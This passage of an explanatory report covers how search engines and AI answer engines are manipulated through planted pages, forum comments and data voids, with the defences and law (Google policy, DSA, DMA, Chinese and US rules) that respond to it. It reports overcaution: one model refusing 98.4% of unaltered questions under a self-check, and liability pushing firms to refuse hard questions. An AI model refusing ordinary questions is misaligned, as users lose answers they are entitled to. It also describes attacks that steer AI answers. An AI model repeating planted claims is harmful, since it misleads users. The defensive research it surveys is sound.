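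Google's site reputation policy applies when a site hosts someone else's content mainly because the host already ranks well. Google gives the example of a medical site with a "best casinos" page. Its reviewers consider whether the page matches the host's design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether copies appear elsewhere, but no single factor is decisive. Google would probably penalize an unsigned article promoting cannabis oil on a business magazine's site if readers couldn't reach it from the site's menus. It probably wouldn't penalize a freelancer's original interviews with chefs in a news site's new cooking section, even if they included affiliate links.

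Google also has automated systems that treat a very different section of a site as a separate site, so that the section no longer benefits from the main site's reputation, according to *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024).

Google's penalty for violating its site reputation policy now depends on where the searcher is. Publishers had complained to the EU about the policy, Euronext reports. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions, or penalties that follow a human review, have not affected results in the European Economic Area since 30 August. Google may instead rank the offending section of a site separately there. Researchers could compare the two methods by running the same searches inside and outside the area, although they would have to allow for other regional differences.

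Google's site reputation policy exempts forums and comment sections. Google separately bans spam that users post on them, but a single friendly mention of a product is hard to recognise as spam. An attacker can therefore exploit a forum's reputation by posting there, without buying space from its owner.

### A clarification or a new rule?

In May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the change as a clarification. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google said it was already enforcing these rules before the BBC's hot-dog demonstration drew attention to the problem.

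Google's label doesn't show whether its practice changed. A month earlier, Google had used the heading "Clarifying the use of spam reports" for an entry saying it "may now use" reports from the public to take manual action. That was a new practice, and Google called it a "change" nine days later.

Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into an AI answer. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* notes that Google began a spam update in June 2026 under the new policy wording but hadn't explained how it would detect this kind of manipulation. It is also unclear how Google distinguishes earning mentions on popular sites from planting them.

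Other companies have taken narrower steps. In its Bing guidelines, Microsoft forbids keyword stuffing and link schemes and warns that prompt injection can get a site demoted or removed. OpenAI tells publishers how to let its search crawler in and says that nobody can guarantee a top place in ChatGPT search. Perplexity has released BrowseSafe, a model that detects malicious instructions in web pages, to protect users of AI browsers. A detector like this wouldn't catch false claims that come without such instructions.

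### Filling a data void

When a false page ranks first because no accurate page competes with it, accurate publishers can add pages that do. Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Data Void Exploits*, measure which side is ahead by adding up 1/rank for each side's pages. If misleading pages rank first and fourth, their side scores 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Corrections in second, third and fifth place score 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5, or about 1.03, so the misleading side is ahead despite having fewer pages.

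The study applied this measure to searches for Nellie Ohr, whose name spread in 2017 through a conspiracy theory about the investigation of Donald Trump's links to Russia. It used Google's date filter to approximate past results and GPT-3.5 to classify the top 50 pages. Pages supporting the theory filled the results first. Each side's prominence then rose and fell for about two years, and corrections did best when major news organisations covered the story. The date filter can't fully recover what people saw at the time, because pages may since have changed or disappeared.

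Mannino and colleagues also simulated the contest as a game, using Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for the web. In each turn, a "disinformer" and a "mitigator" could each publish one page from a fixed supply. The mitigator chose pages at random, by relevance and influence, or by relevance, influence and cost. Publishing the most relevant and influential pages first beat random choice 95% of the time.

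That result is modest, because random choice is a weak baseline and a strategy can beat it without outranking the false pages. It mainly supports acting early. Every strategy uses the same fixed supply, so the order of publication matters most before the mitigator has published much of it.

The aggressive strategy also needs influential pages, which a small organisation may not have. The Millbrook water company would first have to learn that people were searching for "why is the mayor hiding the Millbrook lead results". It could then write a page for them, but might need a newspaper or public agency to publish it or link to it.

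### Banners that come and go

Google can also warn people that search results may be poor. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. They collected results in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and about 1% of the queries returned a warning banner. The banners warned that results were changing quickly, that few good matches existed, or that the results might be unreliable.

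Google's reliability warnings were especially rare, and they appeared and disappeared over short periods even when the results were almost the same. They stopped appearing in August 2024, though the average quality of the results had hardly changed. The researchers' models identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had marked. That ratio depends on how well the models recognise a bad set of results, but the inconsistency of the warnings is visible without the models.

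Even a consistent banner might not help much, since a general warning did little in the vaccination experiment described earlier.

If Google published exactly what triggers a warning or a penalty, spammers could adjust their pages until they passed. But without that information, auditors who see that a warning banner has disappeared can't tell whether Google found a better method or gave up. The secrecy also affects ordinary publishers. Google notifies site owners of manual actions, but Search Engine Journal points out that no dashboard shows whether an AI answer used or passed over their pages.

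Academic researchers face the same choice. Carragher and colleagues published a list of 250 link schemes, which lets others check their work but also shows the operators which domains to abandon.

### Screening what the model reads

AI answer engines can also try to stop manipulation after they retrieve a page. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many more model calls a deep-research agent would need if a language model inspected sources before the agent used them. Checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11%, while checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They did not measure how many planted comments these checks would catch.

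Fluency filters failed in testing because the planted comments were slightly more fluent than genuine ones. A filter that discards awkward text would keep the promotion and delete real people's posts. Checking the finished report didn't work either. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so a manipulated report differed less from the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions differed from each other.

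Blocking forums would remove first-hand advice along with the planted comments, and some of that advice is already being lost. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a Reddit community for "biohackers" banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies were planting promotional content for AI systems to pick up. The ban also stops genuine users from posting about these treatments there.

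### Misinformation that reads like ordinary text

In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested whether existing safety filters catch well-written falsehoods. They began with 1,000 questions and the top Google results for each. A language model rewrote one of the five pages for each question in two ways. One version kept the facts and improved the presentation, while the other also inserted a false claim, with support such as invented experts and studies. Automated quality checks and a human review reduced the set to 247 questions.

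Three open models then answered the questions using passages from the retrieved pages. An answer scored 1 if it stated the false claim outright and 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth. The table shows the average score as a percentage and the share of passages that each filter removed.

| Filter | Attack score | Removed when a page was false | Removed when all pages were untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
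| None | 55.7% | – | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 10.3% | 2.3% |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 look for harmful content such as hate speech or dangerous instructions, so they were unlikely to remove a calm but false paragraph. Zheng and colleagues also had models check their own answers against the retrieved passages. With this check, one model refused to answer 98.4% of the questions even when nobody had altered a page. This kind of check can't do much against a planted page, because the false answer matches its source.

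The study also reports that Granite Guardian sometimes made attacks more effective. With one model, results got worse for 74 questions and better for 57. The study attributes this to the filter removing accurate passages that contradicted the false claim. But the filter removed only about 17 of roughly 2,780 passages (0.6%), so it can't have caused most of those 131 changes. Ordinary variation in the answers or the grading is a more likely explanation.

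C-GEO Guard, the researchers' own detector, did much better. It blocks passages that resemble known types of manipulation, such as fake citations, and they trained it on rewritten pages for other questions. Answer quality and accuracy hardly changed on average. However, the detector still removed 2.3% of passages when none of the pages had been rewritten. If each answer draws on 12 passages and the errors are independent, about a quarter of ordinary answers would lose at least one legitimate passage. Readers may not notice the missing passage, but its publisher could lose a citation.

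Some of the detector's success came from recognising pages written under the attack instructions used in its training, which required the false claim to appear at least three times. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the pages under independently written instructions without that requirement, the guard reduced the attack score by less, from 50.6% to 34.4%. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

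### When the defence punishes good presentation

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) try to stop a different kind of page, one rewritten to appeal more to a language model while keeping its facts. They treat this kind of rewrite as an "attack". Zheng and colleagues treat almost the same kind of rewrite as legitimate, and count it as an error when a filter blocks it.

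Li and colleagues' system, GEO Defender, works in two stages. The first retrains a reranker to put the original page and another ordinary page above the rewritten one. It measures how much training has changed a page's standing as:

r(d) = ln(new ranking probability / old ranking probability)

If a page's probability falls from 40% to 10%, r is ln(0.25), or about −1.39. Training lowers r for rewritten pages relative to ordinary ones, and a further term discourages changes to the order of the ordinary pages. In the second stage, the language model receives written advice on using sources. Another model compiled this advice by comparing successful and failed defences.

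Each test question came with ten pages, one of them rewritten by one of seven methods. Across five language models, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. The next table shows the results for GPT-5.5. The last column compares the use of ordinary pages with their use when no page had been rewritten.

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages |
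|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written advice only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both stages | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The fixed warning made GPT-5.5 less likely to use any source, including good ones. Adding the second stage to the reranker stopped a further 5% of answers from using the rewritten page but reduced the use of ordinary pages by 12 percentage points, so the reranker alone may be the best choice for this model.

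These figures don't show how often the answers would have used the original page. If that rate was 30%, a fair defence would return the page to 30%, and pushing it down to 6% would punish the publisher for improving the presentation. A small clinic that adds accurate statistics and references to its website could suffer the same penalty. Larger publishers might too, but they have more links and readers to rely on.

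### Why accuracy is harder to judge than spam

A search engine can recognise many kinds of spam from signs such as copied text or link counts, but judging whether a page is accurate requires knowledge of the world. Neither C-GEO Guard nor GEO Defender checks facts, so a false claim in plain prose could get past both.

Ratings of whole websites are a common substitute, but they miss a false page on a good site and can look partisan. In Carragher and colleagues' data, most of the unreliable sites with political labels were on the extreme right. The link-scheme rule still separated reliable from unreliable sites about as well after the researchers adjusted the data to reduce the influence of political leaning. That result may not persuade a publisher who distrusts the ratings.

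In June 2025, Google announced that it would phase out search support for ClaimReview, the code that fact-checkers add to their pages so that search engines can display their verdicts. Google said the change was meant to simplify the results page.

Google bans some falsehoods that can be checked against a clear standard, such as fake customer-support details. A phone number, for example, can be checked on the company's own website. The Millbrook report is harder to check because the forger disputes the water company's measurements, which are the evidence it would be checked against.

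## Law and public policy

Google's spam policies are company rules, so a publisher who buys links risks losing rank but usually breaks no law. Legal trouble is more likely if the publisher is selling something. In Millbrook, advertising law can apply to the filter firm, which hides its connection to a page written to sell filters, but not to the forger, who sells nothing. The mayor might still sue the forger for defamation. Other laws impose duties on the platforms that rank both pages, but the strictest apply only to the largest platforms. If a small AI search product repeats the forged report and the report defames nobody, there may be no one to hold legally responsible.

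### What the EU asks of large search engines

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, puts extra duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" of their services, including illegal content and harm to public health, elections and fundamental rights. They must also consider how deliberate manipulation of the service, including through link farms and planted pages, affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing how they rank results. Independent auditors check compliance each year, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

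These duties apply to the system as a whole. Most false statements are legal in the EU, so the Commission can't order Google to remove the Millbrook report merely because it is false. The Commission can ask whether Google considered that forged health warnings might rank highly, and what it did to reduce that risk. Google could give good answers to both questions and still rank the forgery first. The law fits commercial manipulation less well. Article 34 lists consumer protection among the fundamental rights, but a biased list of bicycles is hard to describe as a systemic risk.

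The Code of Conduct on Disinformation adds voluntary commitments. It dates from 2018 and became a recognised code under the DSA on 1 July 2025. Its 42 signatories include Google for its search engine and Microsoft for Bing. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, which describes the version before July 2025, signatories agree to keep an up-to-date list of manipulative tactics, help users find authoritative sources and give researchers better access to data.

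Companies can choose which of the Code's commitments to accept. Microsoft did not sign Bing up to Commitment 14, which covers manipulative behaviour, because it considered the listed tactics specific to social media. That reasoning has some merit, since fake accounts usually post on platforms that a search engine doesn't run. But it means the Code barely addresses the tactics that do target search, such as link schemes and planted pages. Microsoft describes Bing's ranking systems as its main defence against manipulation.

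### Which AI answer engines the DSA covers

Lawyers had debated whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the law should look at what such a service does for its users. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission agreed in the case of ChatGPT and designated it a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with that status. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web.

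According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the category now contains three services: Google Search, with 364 million declared monthly users in the EU; ChatGPT's search function, with 159.1 million; and Bing, with 119 million. Perplexity and other stand-alone answer engines are outside it. The Commission designated Reddit as a very large platform on the same day, which is relevant because several AI engines often cite Reddit.

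The new duties have not started yet. The companies have four months to comply, which puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, as PPC Land reports, rather than the end of November, as Hajdari reports. Enforcement will probably take much longer. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu two years after designating it in May 2024, and at that pace a fine for OpenAI would come in August 2028.

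Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. They are less sure that it must cover answers ChatGPT writes without searching, though they think the chat function might count as one of the "related systems" that the Digital Services Act also covers. If it doesn't, the assessment would cover a false claim that ChatGPT repeats from a planted page, but might not cover the same claim if the model learned it in training.

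Google's AI Overviews fall under the DSA as part of Google Search. *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* (Ferrari, 2025) reports that Google gave the Commission a risk assessment before launching them in the EU. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that investigates algorithms, still complained that it was "mysterious" whether and how Google had assessed the risks. These accounts are compatible, because a company can give the regulator its assessment without publishing it.

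Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) reports that the Italian regulator AGCOM passed another complaint to the Commission in April. Like AlgorithmWatch's complaint, it is mainly about news publishers losing readers to AI answers. Neither complaint tests what a search engine must do about planted pages.

### When a spam rule becomes a competition problem

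A second EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), limits how "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on, may treat those businesses. On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's site reputation policy, which targets third-party content placed on a site to benefit from that site's reputation in search rankings. According to CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*, the Commission was examining whether Google's penalties met the requirement in Articles 6(5) and 6(12) to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The Commission saw signs that Google was demoting news sites for carrying content from commercial partners, a practice the Commission considered a common and legitimate way to earn money.

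The European Publishers Council's *European Press Publishers Call for EC Measures Against Google’s "Site Reputation Abuse"*, a joint statement by four press associations, complains that Google imposes opaque manual penalties without considering how carefully publishers edit the content. It reports sharp drops in rank in at least five countries, including for pages by freelance journalists, and says many publishers keep quiet because they fear retaliation. The statement gives no traffic figures, so readers can't tell how large the losses were or how many of the demotions were justified.

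Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* replies that the policy stops sites from buying a better ranking. In its example, a payday lender pays a respected site to host its page, and searchers think they are dealing with the site. Google adds that a German court dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied. Some small publishers have also objected to the Commission's case. PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers' spam revenue while small sites burned* quotes the content strategist Lars Lofgren, who estimated that Forbes Marketplace made $300 million to $400 million a year from such content. He accused the EU of defending media companies that "sell out their brands".

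Google first offered changes in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). In August it stopped applying the penalties to searches in the European Economic Area. In *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, Meijer (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor what replaced it. "Repeal" overstates the change, because Google may still rank the outside content separately from its host. PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) notes that the announcement came with no finding against Google and no statement that the case was closed. The Commission's 12-month target for finishing the investigation passed in November.

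ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from an American technology think tank, warns that the change could let more low-quality content into European results. That is possible, but ITIF has no before-and-after measurements. Ranking pages separately stops them from benefiting from the host site's reputation without also penalizing them, so in principle it should address most of Google's concern as well as the publishers'. Its weakness is that it is slow, since Google says the separation happens "over time" and a casino page can earn a lot in a few weeks.

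The publishers' complaint about procedure seems stronger to me than their defence of the content. Google writes the rule, decides who broke it and hears the appeal. It now offers mediation to "eligible" sites, but PPC Land notes that Google hasn't said which sites qualify, who will mediate or whether it will be bound by the outcome.

Google also has its own interests in the ranking. In a separate case, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google ranked its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than rivals'. The Commission fined it €890 million.

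### China's labelling duty and "data poisoning"

Chinese law aims more directly at the people who produce the content. Tang and colleagues, who traced the commercial GEO network described earlier, explain that the Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable to readers as advertisements. A 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online content that promotes goods or services without an advertising label. An unlabelled list that ranks a paying client first can therefore be illegal even if every claim in it is true.

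After the consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI. A bulletin from the campaign's second phase listed malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning. Engineers normally use "data poisoning" to mean tampering with a model's training data. The bulletin uses the term more broadly, since an assistant can repeat a planted article that it retrieved but was never trained on.

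The campaign has targeted individual vendors and articles, but the network uses thousands of accounts and can replace the ones it loses. Since the start of 2025, 264 of its main accounts have openly advertised GEO services in the titles of 2,628 articles. After the broadcast, the network changed its formats but kept publishing.

The breadth of the idea of "poisoning" AI answers is also a danger, because the Cyberspace Administration enforces China's political censorship too. If it can punish people for poisoning, it could use that power against a critic of the government as easily as against a seller of liver tablets.

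### American and British rules

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising and advises people who promote a product to disclose any payment. An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also bans companies from presenting a review site they control as independent. The invented customer reviews that the CORE attack produced in the laboratory would be illegal on a real shop's page.

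The FTC has also acted against paid rankings. In 2020 the student-loan comparison site LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle charges that it sold higher positions in rankings it described as objective. But the rule on reviews doesn't mention links bought to raise a page in search results, and a company that ranks itself first on its own website, under its own name, isn't pretending to be independent. The FTC has even less power over political manipulation, because it regulates commerce and the First Amendment protects most false political speech.

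The First Amendment may protect search rankings. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a company that sold advertising links on highly ranked sites sued Google for cutting the company's PageRank score. A federal court in Oklahoma held that the score was an opinion and therefore protected speech. In 2014 a federal court in New York compared a search engine's choices to a newspaper editor's and dismissed a suit by democracy activists who accused Baidu of blocking their writing from its results.

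The comparison is convincing where a company decides that some kinds of page deserve less prominence, but less so where software orders pages by what people clicked, because no editor holds the view that the order supposedly expresses. The Supreme Court left room for this distinction in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it treated the curation of social media feeds as expression but did not rule on algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Search engines rank pages in both ways. An American version of Article 35 would therefore probably face a constitutional challenge, at least where it affected lawful pages. First Amendment protection also helps Google demote spammers without having to win a lawsuit against each one.

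Britain banned fake reviews in 2025. Its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has given Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed that Google rank businesses fairly and give them an effective way to complain. The European Publishers Council welcomed a related proposal on how Google's AI features use publishers' work, but warned that its effectiveness would depend on whether publishers had a real and enforceable choice. These rules would mostly protect the businesses that Google ranks and would benefit searchers only indirectly.

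### Opening the data to outside auditors

Audits can't show how many people ask the questions that bring up manipulated pages. Under Article 40 of the DSA, vetted researchers can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch has used Article 40 to ask Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI Overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the same right to apply to ChatGPT, along with a broader right for non-profit groups to collect publicly visible data from its interface.

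Search histories are very private, which is a serious objection to sharing them with researchers. In 2006 AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with their names removed, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from what she had typed. Companies can reduce this risk by leaving out queries that only a few people made, but data voids occur in rare queries, so this would also remove much of what researchers on manipulation need. Letting researchers study the full records on the company's own computers would be a better compromise, although the company would then see what they were looking for.

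A legal right to access data can also produce little research. PPC Land reports that Germany's DSA coordinator had received eight applications for data by the end of 2025, and that researchers withdrew six of them. Regulators decide who counts as a vetted researcher, which gives them some influence over which questions researchers can study.

### Labels that an AI answer can drop

Disclosure is the least controversial of the main proposals, and regulators in China, the EU and the United States already require it in some form. EU consumer law bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content and requires search services to disclose payments for higher rankings. From 2027 ChatGPT will also need a public archive of its advertisements.

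That archive covers only what advertisers pay OpenAI. If a bicycle maker pays an agency to publish 1,000 articles and ChatGPT cites one, OpenAI receives no money and has nothing to declare. Labelling the article as paid promotion may not help, because the assistant can repeat the recommendation without the label. Regulators could require AI companies to include such labels in their answers, but sellers who already hide the payment would keep hiding it. A strict rule might make unlabelled promotion more valuable, because only unlabelled promotion would still look independent.

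### Paying to fill data voids

Golebiewski and boyd argued that some data voids can't be closed unless someone writes new content. Few publishers would earn enough from a page on an obscure query to justify writing it, so governments, foundations or search companies would probably have to pay for it.

Whoever pays for such pages also chooses which questions get answered and who answers them. A town council that funded a page titled "Why the mayor is not hiding the Millbrook lead results" would be correcting a lie but also defending its own mayor, and readers would have good reason to be suspicious. Governments have much more money for this than local newspapers do, and Waight and colleagues' findings suggest that the pages could influence language models too. Paying for raw material, such as independent water tests with published results, would be safer than paying for conclusions, but it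 would be slower, which is a drawback in breaking news.

### Liability for AI answers

A search engine is generally not responsible for the content of the pages it lists, but German authorities have begun to treat AI answers differently. Euronext's *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law* reports that a Munich court held Google could be directly liable for allegedly false statements in an AI Overview, because the summary was Google's own content. The media regulator ZAK likewise calls AI search engines and chatbots "content providers" and says the DSA's liability exemption doesn't cover them in these cases.

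American law may reach a similar result. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for information that someone else provides, but the two politicians who wrote it have said it shouldn't cover text that an AI model generates.

Liability for repeating false claims would give companies a reason to check claims that could hurt someone, such as an accusation against a mayor or a fake support number. It would do little about falsehoods with no identifiable victim, such as an invented battlefield success, because nobody would have a reason to sue. It would also leave manipulators unpunished, since a company could pay damages for repeating a planted page while the person who planted it stayed anonymous.

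The more worrying effect is on the companies' choice of sources. No company can verify every sentence in a billion answers a day, so the easy way to avoid lawsuits is to refuse difficult questions or rely on official sources and large publishers. These sources are usually better, but not always. In Flint, Michigan, officials insisted for much of 2015 that the tap water was safe, while a local paediatrician and university researchers published evidence of lead. An answer engine that relied only on official sources would have repeated the officials' claim.
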